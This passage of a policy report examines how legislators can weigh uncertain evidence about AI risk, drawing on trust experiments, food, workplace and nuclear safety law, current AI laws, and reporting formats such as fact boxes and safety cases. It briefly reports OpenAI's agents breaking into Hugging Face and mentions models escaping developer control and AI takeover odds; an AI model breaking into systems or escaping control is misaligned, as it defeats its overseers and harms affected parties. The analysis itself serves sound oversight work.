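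Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. In November 2020, before the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines was widely known, they asked 328 people in the UK to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. Half read a confident statement that the vaccine was 60% effective and "will significantly drive down the infection rate". The other half read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then read that the best research put its effectiveness nearer 40%.

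Before the bad news, both groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine. Afterwards, trust fell in both groups, but trust and willingness to be vaccinated both fell further among those who had read the confident version.

The cautious announcement was wrong too, since 40% is outside its range of 50% to 70%, but it still seems to have protected the speaker from losing trust. The two announcements differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show whether the range, the explanation or the word "hopefully" was responsible.

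In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues found similar protection in an experiment with 800 people, in which a health authority's statement that a vaccine was not linked to heart inflammation was later overturned. Batteux and colleagues cite mixed results from other fields. After a terrorist attack, people thought intelligence forecasters more credible if the forecasters had admitted uncertainty, but a study of geological forecasts found no such difference.

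Sounding certain can still win support for a while. Kreps and Kriner (2020) ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans on COVID-19 science, including projections. Emphasising uncertainty reduced trust in science in some contexts, and playing it down could raise support for policies based on the science. When the projections were later reversed, that gain in support could shrink, and trust in science could fall. Someone who needs one vote next week might accept that risk, but it is a bad one for a researcher who expects to testify for years. Colleagues who never made the confident claim may also be trusted less.

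The risk is greatest for reassurance, because a single counterexample can refute "this is safe", as British ministers learned with BSE. A confident warning is safer for the speaker if it has no date, since nobody can show that it was wrong, but legislators can do little with it. If someone confidently forecast a catastrophe by 2030 and nothing happened, they would be discredited in 2031, while a forecaster who had put the chance at 10% would have nothing to retract.

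Campaigners can also be firm about what to do without being certain about what will happen. People insure their houses against fire without believing a fire is likely. Similarly, a witness can be blunt enough to satisfy a politician and still give an honest estimate by saying, "I think the chance is about one in ten, and that is far too high to allow."

### Trusting the witness and backing the policy

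The pandemic studies measured both trust and willingness to act, which can move in opposite directions. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues found that openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but increased trust. The experiments had more than 13,000 participants, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

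The same split appeared with nuclear power. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) gave people in the UK either a persuasive text about a new power station or a balanced one. The balanced text covered risks as well as benefits, described the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings. Readers of the persuasive text were more supportive of nuclear power but rated the text as less trustworthy. Because the texts differed in several ways, we can't attribute the result to the disclosure of uncertainty alone.

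In a similar experiment on vaccines, readers overall trusted the balanced text about as much as the persuasive one, and those who doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced text more. Willingness to be vaccinated was the same whichever text people read.

So the campaigners who want simpler warnings may be right that a one-sided message wins more support, at least at first. Whether that justifies using one depends on the speaker's job. An advocate's job is to win the vote, but a tester or scientific adviser is there to help legislators decide. The adviser has done that well if legislators understand the evidence, even if they then vote against what the adviser would have chosen.

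### What carries over to a hearing

None of the experiments described here used legislators. Most participants came from online panels, and most of the studies that Dries, Schneider and colleagues pooled used fictitious communicators. Vivalt and Coville studied policymakers, but they measured how evidence changed the policymakers' beliefs, not how much they trusted the person presenting it. In a hearing, unlike in these experiments, the audience is partisan, the witness often has something to gain, and opponents are listening.

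The best evidence on divided audiences comes from *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025). In one experiment, 1,001 Americans first said whether they thought extreme weather had become more common since 1900. They then read that hurricanes either had or had not become more frequent, with or without an explanation of why the evidence was uncertain. When the text admitted uncertainty, people inclined to agree with the finding trusted it and its source less, while people inclined to doubt it trusted both more. The admission removed the otherwise close link between people's trust and their existing beliefs. An experiment on vaccine safety with 601 people showed the same overall pattern.

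Suppose half of a committee fears AI and the other half thinks the fears are exaggerated. If the pattern holds, a researcher who admits uncertainty about a warning will lose some trust among the fearful members and gain some among the doubters. This gives speakers a reason to sound certain when rallying supporters, but to admit uncertainty when they need a few doubters to make a majority. When a company offers reassurance, the doubters are the members who fear AI, so they are the most likely to respond well if the company admits uncertainty.

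People's existing views don't always affect how they react to uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues found that views on immigration made no difference to how people reacted to uncertainty about migration figures. Dries and colleagues suggest that the messages in that study may not have been controversial enough to show an effect.

How much criticism damages trust also depends on who makes it. In Kreps and Kriner's experiments, criticism of COVID-19 science from Democratic politicians damaged trust more than criticism from Republicans did, perhaps because people expected it less. By the same logic, a sceptical question from a legislator who usually sides with the witness might do more harm than a hostile speech from an opponent.

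A committee could reduce the loss of trust by explaining, before any witness speaks, that good evidence is usually uncertain. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* suggests that this message may work better if it comes from someone other than the person admitting the uncertainty. The committee's own researchers could deliver it in a briefing, although nobody seems to have tested this.

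Findings about statistics offices are hardest to apply to witnesses who have a stake in the outcome. Statistics offices gain little by exaggerating their margins of error, but companies have sometimes profited from doubt. Dries, McDowell and colleagues note that some groups have used uncertainty strategically to weaken trust in the evidence on climate change and on the link between tobacco and cancer. An AI company could do the same by stressing that nobody has proved its model dangerous, which helps it wherever the regulator bears the burden of proof.

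Legislators who already distrust a company may also hear an admission of uncertainty as an excuse. According to a summary of earlier research in *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty*, a paper on personalised nutrition, people are more likely to mistrust claims of absolute safety than admissions of uncertainty. But where trust is already low, they may take such an admission as a sign that nobody is accountable.

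Legislators can check whether a company admits only the uncertainty that helps its case. A witness who says that the tests may have overstated the model's abilities should be equally ready to say that they may have missed some, and that the safeguards may work less well in use than in testing. If the company expresses doubts about the evidence of danger but none about its safeguards, the committee has good reason to be suspicious.

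## What level of safety do laws require?

Even when experts are open about uncertainty, legislators must still decide how much risk to allow. In 1958 the US Congress prohibited any risk of one kind, and regulators later spent years looking for a way around that decision. Rules on pesticides, workplaces and nuclear reactors have since used weaker standards, some numerical. By December 2026 the EU and three US states had passed laws on advanced AI, but none limits how likely a catastrophe may be.

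### Zero risk in food

Under the Delaney Clause of the US federal law on food additives, no additive counts as safe "if it is found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". This applies regardless of dose, so if a very large amount of a substance gives rats tumours, manufacturers may not add even a trace of it to food.

In 1958 chemists could usually measure residues only down to parts per million. By the 1980s they could often measure parts per billion, so a food could become illegal even though its contents had not changed.

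A law that allowed no failures in AI tests would give developers a reason to run the smallest test they legally could. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 99% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure, but almost no chance of getting through 100,000.

In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed banning saccharin under the clause, after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats fed very high doses. Saccharin was the only artificial sweetener on the US market at the time, and after a public outcry Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. Researchers later found that the tumours came from a process specific to rats, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

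Regulators also tried to read an exception for negligible risks into the law. In 1986 the FDA approved the dye Orange No. 17 for cosmetics, a use covered by a near-identical clause. The agency estimated that the lifetime cancer risk was at most one in 19 billion. At that risk, the dye would probably not have caused a single case of cancer even if everyone then alive had used it. A federal appeals court still overturned the approval in 1987 because the law had no exception for small risks.

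In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would tolerate cancer-causing pesticide residues in processed food if the lifetime risk was no more than about one in a million. An appeals court ended that policy in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a case about four pesticides. It held that Congress had meant to ban cancer-causing additives however small the risk, and that only Congress could change the rule.

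The strict rule didn't minimise cancer. It applied to residues that became concentrated in processed food, while raw food fell under a standard that weighed costs against benefits, so a pesticide could be legal on tomatoes but illegal in tomato paste. In 1987 the National Research Council warned that the rule could keep older, more dangerous pesticides in use by blocking replacements that carried a very small cancer risk.

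Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause with the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which passed without a vote against it. A residue now legally counts as safe if there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's total exposure to it. That wording sounds close to a guarantee and gives no number, but the House committee that handled the bill wrote in its report that it expected the EPA to accept a lifetime cancer risk of about one in a million. If all of the roughly 270 million Americans at the time had faced that risk, about 270 would have developed cancer as a result.

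### The case for absolute rules

The Delaney Clause still covers other additives. In January 2025 the FDA cited it when withdrawing approval of the food dye Red No. 3, although the agency said the dye causes cancer in male rats in a way that doesn't occur in humans. The rule has advantages, even if it leads to decisions that are easy to mock.

One advantage of a flat ban on carcinogens is that a regulator has to show only that a substance causes cancer, without estimating how many people it will harm. Those estimates can be very unreliable. The estimates for saccharin that the National Academy of Sciences compiled in 1978 differed by a factor of more than a million, so a rule that allowed "small" risks would have given no clear answer.

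An absolute rule is also hard to weaken gradually. An additive with a one-in-a-million risk is nearly harmless, but a person who eats a thousand such additives has a risk of about one in 1,000. An agency that decides case by case might approve all of them, and companies can press it to relax the limit a little each time. To relax a ban, they have to persuade Congress in public.

AI companies' voluntary policies show how safety standards can erode. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined 12 developers' frameworks and found that some revisions had weakened commitments without clear justification. Several developers also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own policy.

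Absolute rules work best when they ban something people can choose not to do. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring, in which an organisation rates people by their behaviour or character and treats them unfairly as a result. A company can comply by not building such a system. An absolute rule against chatbot failures would work less well, because a company can't prevent every failure just by choosing to.

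### "Safe" at work and near a reactor

The US Supreme Court considered what "safe" means in a 1980 case about benzene, which causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It assumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe, so it set the limit as low as it thought industry could manage.

The court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. In the lead opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and that people don't usually call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. Before setting a new limit, the agency had to show that the existing one left a significant risk. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-1,000 chance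 of dying from regularly inhaling petrol fumes significant. He left the agency to decide where a risk becomes significant between those two odds, which differ by a factor of a million.

Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the benzene ruling put the burden of medical uncertainty on workers. The agency eventually produced the risk estimates, and in 1987 it restored the limit of 1 part per million. An AI law built on the ruling would require a regulator to show that a model poses a significant risk. A finding that testers "cannot rule out" a danger would probably not be enough.

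Nuclear regulators went further and chose numbers. In 1986, after years of debate about how safe was safe enough, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published two goals for the risk from reactor accidents:

- For the average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of being killed soon after an accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of dying from cancer because of the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

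About five in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, and the first goal allows a thousandth of that risk, or about five in 10 million a year. The second goal covers the later cancer deaths that the summary of WASH-1400 had left out. Nobody can observe risks this small directly, so the Commission's staff came to use a more practical target of less than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

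A plant that is estimated to miss one of the goals doesn't automatically lose its licence, because licences depend on "adequate protection" of the public, which has no numerical definition. But legislators can use the goals to see how much risk the regulator considers tolerable and compare it with the risks of everyday life, and anyone who thinks 0.1% is too high can object.

The same approach can be applied to AI. If each person may face a risk of at most five in 10 million a year, the same limit applies to the probability of AI killing everyone. Evan Hubinger's personal estimate of that probability, more than 10% within a decade, works out at around 1% a year, about 20,000 times the limit. This is one researcher's judgement, but even if it is 1,000 times too high, the risk would still exceed what the Commission considered tolerable for people living near a reactor.

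### Standards in AI laws and bills

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Passed, but the main duties don't apply yet | Acceptable residual risk |
| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | A voluntary way to comply with the Act | The developer must find the risks acceptable by criteria it has set out |
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
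| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in stages in 2027 and 2028 | Much the same, with a yearly audit |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Reasonable care |
| US Senate proposal | Under discussion in September | Reasonable steps to prevent harm |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | No superintelligence |

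The EU's AI Act comes closest to describing a level of risk. Developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". The phrase doesn't specify who judges, but in most cases it is the developer. The Act also requires tests against "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, but the developer chooses the numbers.

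Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its code of practice. They then have to define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and allow a safety margin. They may go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. EU officials can check whether a company has followed these steps, but two companies could both follow the code and accept very different risks.

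### California and New York

California's SB 53 contains many exact figures. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. Only certain kinds of incident count, including a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon and a model escaping its developer's control. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

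None of these figures is a probability. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material". A one-in-ten chance surely qualifies and a one-in-a-billion chance probably doesn't, but the law sets no cutoff between them. Large developers must publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. One company could add safeguards once a model doubles an amateur's chance of making a weapon, and another could wait until a model multiplies it by ten. Both would comply if they published their thresholds and kept to them.

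Legislators will see only part of this evidence. Before releasing a model, a large developer has to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, but it may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally, usually every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. From January 2027, the Legislature will get a yearly report on safety incidents with the companies' names removed.

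SB 53 also prohibits a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The rule doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. It seems to cover what a company's witness tells a committee, because it isn't limited to published documents.

Suppose a model has completed 3,000 trials without helping anyone plan a nerve-gas attack, and a witness says there is "no risk" that it ever will. If the witness knows that the trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.1%, that statement would be hard to defend as reasonable. The witness could safely report the trials and the upper bound. An honest estimate that later proves wrong should also be safe, because the exception depends on what was reasonable at the time.

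One reader of the blog post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that companies would respond by saying as little as possible about catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish summaries, so they can't stay completely silent, but they can keep the summaries short and their witnesses vague. The incentive to say little is probably modest. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers narrowed the ban late in the process by adding an exception for good-faith statements. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

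New York's RAISE Act was stricter when Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025. It would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Hochul signed it on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the version she signed in March 2026 closely follows California's law, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

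The amendment repeals and replaces the original article (New York State Senate, 2026). It removes the ban on unreasonable risk and the requirement that outsiders be able to "readily ascertain" whether a developer has followed its safety protocol. Developers must now describe "in detail" how they handle matters such as setting thresholds, which is slightly more than California requires. They must also report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A company can meet all of these requirements and still release a model that most people would consider too dangerous.

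### What the Illinois audit checks

In July 2026, Illinois passed a similar law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor gets unredacted documents, can't have a financial interest in the developer, and reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

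The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe. If a developer's framework allows a great deal of risk and the developer follows it exactly, the developer should pass the audit. Even lawyers describe this loosely. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) refers in the rest of its title to "third-party audits of AI models", though the auditor examines the company's compliance. Akerman, another law firm, writes of "safety audits", but also explains that the law requires transparency and leaves the public to judge the risk, "buyer beware". A legislator who hears in 2028 that a model has "passed its safety audit" should ask whether the speaker means that the model was found safe or that the company was found compliant.

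Auditing compliance is still useful, because a published framework does little good if nobody knows whether the company follows it. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The firm also expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first, since financial auditors may know little about AI safety and AI researchers may never have done a formal audit.

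The sponsors of the three state laws don't consider them sufficient. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on the leading companies to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development, with independent checks. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as saying that progress was likely to move faster than government action.

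### Assurance, care and prohibition

California came close to enacting a general safety standard in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a stricter version of SB 53. An earlier version of the bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models wouldn't pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Shortly before the final votes, lawmakers changed this to a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid such a risk, but Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill.

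Neither reasonable assurance nor reasonable care means certainty, but they require different evidence. Reasonable assurance requires good grounds for believing that the model's risk is low, while reasonable care depends on the developer's conduct. Suppose testers can't rule out that a model would help a novice make a weapon, as happened with Claude Opus 4. The developer might be unable to give reasonable assurance about the model alone, but might still show reasonable care by testing it thoroughly and adding strong safeguards.

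Courts have long experience with reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases. They don't have to treat common industry practice as reasonable, but there is a danger that they might, even if the whole industry is careless. In 1932 a US appeals court found two tugboats unseaworthy because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried radios at the time. But such rulings usually come after the damage, which is too late for the worst AI risks.

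A standard based on conduct may become national law. In September 2026, US senators were considering a "duty of care" for AI developers, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), which cites a Senate aide and a lobbyist. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Unlike in a negligence suit, this could happen before anyone was hurt, and the developer would have the burden of proof, though only about its precautions.

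Eight days later, lawmakers unveiled a bill at the other extreme, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw AI that far surpasses people and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A November 2026 article in Reason magazine said the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, and argued that this would criminalise some of today's AI.

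| | Duty of care | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer has to show | That its precautions are reasonable | That its system is not a banned kind |
| What officials have to decide | How much precaution is enough | Where superintelligence and its precursors begin |
| Likely effect of uncertain test results | More precautions | A dispute about whether the ban applies |

The ban has the strengths of the Delaney Clause. Officials wouldn't need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and companies couldn't bargain the limit upwards one model at a time. But officials would need a test for the banned traits, whereas when Congress passed the clause in 1958, laboratories already knew how to test whether a substance caused cancer in animals. Testers might often be unable to rule out that a model has a banned trait, for the same reasons that inability is hard to prove, and better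 tests would find precursors in more and more systems.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

The UK has no law on advanced AI, so Parliament is starting with the question of what level of safety to require. After a hearing on 13 October 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a report on 18 November that listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The first is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee concluded that the government, advised by researchers and accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept.

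According to the report, the AI Security Institute can't fill the gap because it isn't a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation, so it can't force a company to act when the two disagree about how safe a model is. Without an agreed threshold, the Institute and a company may also agree on every test result but disagree about whether the risk is too high, and more testing can't settle that dispute.

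One of the committee's proposals is a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Taken literally, that duty would be as absolute as the Delaney Clause, but British law already has a more flexible model. Since 1974 employers have had to protect people from harm "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces this duty, has published rough limits. It regards a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for workers, or one in 10,000 for the public, as generally intolerable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, employers must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

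The government hasn't yet chosen any such limits for AI. On 30 November the prime minister told the Liaison Committee that policy would start from four principles: human control, transparency about risks, independent verification, and using AI for good (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Independent experts would check whether developers are managing risks effectively, but "effectively" has no fixed meaning until someone states what level of risk developers should achieve.

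Developers currently decide what level of safety to require, and most haven't stated one clearly. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them.

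The scores depend on the researchers' judgement, and they assess what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a company with a vague framework may still be careful in practice. But vague wording weakens the state laws in particular, because those laws hold companies to their own frameworks. If a framework promises only to keep risks "acceptable", a prosecutor would have trouble proving that the company broke it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53, though the fine can reach $1 million.

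Legislators needn't set every threshold themselves. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a narrow bill that delegates technical decisions, including those about thresholds, because AI changes quickly. That is compatible with the Commons committee's view if setting a threshold is treated as two decisions. How many deaths society will risk for the benefits of AI is a political question, but specialists have most of the knowledge needed to judge which test score corresponds to that risk. When one body makes both decisions, as developers do now, a choice about values can easily look like a technical detail.

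### Probabilities or capabilities?

A legislature that sets a limit can express it as a risk threshold or a capability threshold. A risk threshold specifies a probability and a severity, such as a one-in-10,000 chance per year that a model contributes to more than 1,000 deaths. A capability threshold specifies something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and the safeguards a model with that ability would need.

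Stelling and colleagues favour stating the risk tolerance as a probability and severity of harm. A company that doesn't do this still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't see what that level is. Stelling and colleagues also argue that an explicit figure makes it obvious when a company weakens its standard. A company that raised its limit from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 would have to explain why, but if its standard were only "acceptable" risk, it could quietly reinterpret the word.

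It is hard to work out whether a model meets the limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five groups a year would try to make a biological weapon with a model's help. One in ten would get past its safeguards, and one in 100 of those would succeed because of that help. The chance of an attack is then 5 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about one in 200 a year. To meet a limit of one in 10,000, the safeguards would have to let through only one group in 500 instead of one in ten.

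Suppose nobody knows the last figure well, and informed guesses range from one in ten to one in 10,000. The chance of an attack is then between one in 20 and one in 20,000 a year. That range runs from 500 times the limit to half the limit, and a company could choose the guess that suits it.

For this reason, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, advised the US standards agency NIST against making a model's release depend on how its estimated risk compares with a threshold. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the comments by Schuett, Williams and colleagues, recommends that NIST's guidance also cover capability thresholds. Testers can measure capabilities more directly than risk, so a company would have less room to choose a convenient figure.

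But a capability threshold only makes sense if someone has judged how much risk it represents. If a company decides to add safeguards when a model can help novices make weapons, it has also decided that a model that helps only trained biologists doesn't need them. That may be reasonable if trained biologists rarely want to make weapons, but it depends on the same kind of guess about attackers as the calculation above. Capability thresholds are also hard to apply when a model is too capable for the tests to measure, as Anthropic found in 2026.

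The two kinds of threshold can be combined. In a 2024 paper on risk thresholds, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that companies define the risk they will tolerate, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those capability thresholds when making decisions about a particular model. Similarly, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff turned a goal about deaths into a target for core damage.

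A legislature could set the tolerable risk in law and have a regulator work with outside experts to turn it into capability thresholds. In the weapons example, the regulator would still have to decide what to do when some risk estimates are above the limit and others are below it. If it used the highest credible estimate, developers would need much stronger safeguards or better evidence. If it used the middle one, it would accept a real chance that the true risk is far above what the legislature allowed. The law should specify which estimate to use, because that choice can matter more than the limit.

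## Which reporting formats preserve what the evidence says?

Legislators can compare a risk with a legal limit only if they understand the finding as it was intended. With a good reporting format, readers come away knowing the probability, how much confidence to place in it, and which situations it covers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence applies a similar test to US intelligence reports in its *Analytic Standards* (2015), which states that the message a reader receives "should be the one the analyst intended to send".

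### Likelihood and confidence

The UN climate panel rates its findings on two scales. The likelihood scale gives the probability of an outcome, from "exceptionally unlikely" (under 1%) to "virtually certain" (over 99%). The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and describes how well the evidence supports a finding, based on how much evidence there is, how good it is and how well it agrees. The panel normally uses a likelihood term only when its confidence is high or very high.

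The second scale conveys information that a probability leaves out. Two testers might both estimate a 20% chance that a model would help a novice make a weapon, even though one ran experiments for a year and the other for an afternoon.

The weakness is in the panel's wording. Readers understand its likelihood terms better when numbers are printed beside them, but its confidence terms have no numbers, and in ordinary English "high confidence" means nearly the same thing as "very likely".

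US intelligence agencies have struggled for decades with how to report uncertain evidence. According to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment with percentages in two of its main series of reports in January 1976. It also used letters to show how far analysts trusted their sources, but later dropped the system. Today the Office of the Director of National Intelligence requires analysts to choose from fixed sets of seven likelihood terms, and forbids them to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Under these rules, an analyst assessing an AI model could write, "The model is unlikely to help a novice. We have low confidence in this judgement because only 40 people took part in the study."

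ODNI adopted the ban after senior officials complained that they couldn't follow sentences containing both a likelihood and a confidence level. The ban did not end the confusion, according to a 2019 paper by the National Intelligence University (2024). The agencies agreed on three confidence levels but not on the criteria for each, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. Some combinations also make no sense, such as saying with low confidence that a country will "almost certainly" invade tomorrow, because weak evidence can't justify near-certainty. One option in the paper was to replace confidence levels altogether.

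The UK's probability scale, from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), leaves gaps between its bands so that analysts don't have to argue over a percentage point at the border. For example, "unlikely" means 25% to 35%, and "realistic possibility" means 40% to just under 50%. But an MP who reads that misuse of a model is a "realistic possibility" may not realize that this means nearly an even chance.

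None of these scales suits a failure rate. The lowest US band is 1% to 5%, so a system that fails once in 1,000 uses and one that fails once in a million are both below it. At a million uses a day, the second system has a 63% chance of failing at least once that day, so it is "likely" to fail that day even though it has "almost no chance" of failing in any one use. A likelihood term therefore needs a unit, such as per use or per year.

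Other parts of the US standards would transfer well. They require analysts to explain, without boilerplate, how a judgement differs from earlier ones, and to name developments that would change it. Under the first requirement, OpenAI could not have repeated its wording about "definitive evidence" from one model to the next without explaining whether the evidence had changed.

### Fact boxes and evidence tables

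Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two doctors, designed a one-page "drug facts box" for patients. It shows, side by side, the number or percentage of people who had each benefit and side effect on the drug and on a placebo or another drug. In 2009 they and a colleague published two randomised trials in which adults saw drug advertisements with either the box or the usual small print. In one trial, 68% of those who saw the box chose the more effective of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw the small print. In the other, 72% of those who saw the box could say how much a cholesterol drug reduced risk, compared with 9%.

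That is stronger evidence than most formats have, because the trials measured what readers understood. An AI version of the box could compare a new model with the previous one, or people using the model with people using only a web search. But a box needs measured outcomes, so it would suit dangerous medical advice, which testers can count, much better than an AI takeover.

Medical researchers also rate the evidence behind such figures, most often with a system called GRADE. Each finding gets a certainty rating of high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and loses a level or more for problems such as bias, small numbers or "indirectness", which means the study measured something other than what the decision depends on. Researchers then put the results in a table that shows the risk with and without the treatment, the number of participants and the rating.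 In a small trial of these tables, readers who had one found the key information in about 90 seconds on average, compared with four minutes for readers who didn't.

Indirectness is the usual problem with tests of dangerous capabilities. In the hypothetical study, 40 volunteers attempted a laboratory task, half of them with a model's help. Its rating could start at high because the volunteers were randomly assigned. It would then drop at least one level for the small sample and another for testing a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, which leaves it at low or below. The table would list both reasons, so a legislator could see that a larger study would fix only the first.

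Someone who sees "low" beside a finding about biological weapons may think the rating describes the danger instead of the evidence. The label "low-certainty evidence" is therefore safer than "low" by itself.

### Single numbers for Congress

The US Congress already receives uncertain forecasts about nearly every bill that a full committee approves. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what each bill would cost or save over ten years, usually as a single figure. CBO (2025) explains in a primer that this figure generally falls in the middle of the most likely outcomes. The primer also describes six common sources of error, such as vague wording in a bill. For one bill that would have paid to clean up spills of hazardous materials, CBO expected about 80 spills a year at an average of $230,000 each, or about $18 million in total. It also expected most spills to cost less than the average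 and the worst to cost several times more, but readers could not tell this from the total.

*Broken Budgeting* (Sarin, 2026) calls these estimates, known as scores, "dispositive of policy outcomes", meaning that they often settle what happens to a bill.

The economist Charles Manski has long criticised CBO for giving Congress more certainty than the evidence supports. Manski (2014) proposed giving each bill a low and a high score. Where budget rules require one number, CBO could pick a point in the range by a fixed convention. Manski acknowledged that CBO had an admirable reputation for impartiality and that it might be best to keep the current practice, but feared that "the social contract to accept CBO scores will eventually break down". In a column for economists, he argued that CBO should act before a disgruntled group in Congress or the media exposed the problem.

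CBO sometimes gives ranges. In January 2026 a member of Congress asked it to prioritise a bill about payments for medicines, and CBO (2026) replied that it expected to provide a range of estimated effects by late spring.

For AI evidence, a range would help a legislator see that 0.1% is an upper bound and not a best estimate. It would also let a company quote only the low end and a critic only the high end. Publishing a best estimate within the range makes such selective quoting harder to defend, though it requires testers to commit to a single figure. They should also state how confident they are that the range contains the true value.

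CBO also publishes its errors. CBO (2026) reports that its June 2024 projection of federal revenue in 2025 was 6% too low after adjustment for new laws, about the same as its average error since 1983. A legislator who knows this record can judge how much to rely on the next projection. AI developers could build a similar record by publishing the failure rate they predicted before each release beside the rate they later found in use.

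### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure as claims, arguments and evidence. For an AI system that answers questions about medicines, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe for adults asking about common drugs. A supporting claim might be that fewer than one answer in 1,000 recommends a dangerous dose. The evidence would be the test results, and the argument would explain why the test questions resemble what patients ask.

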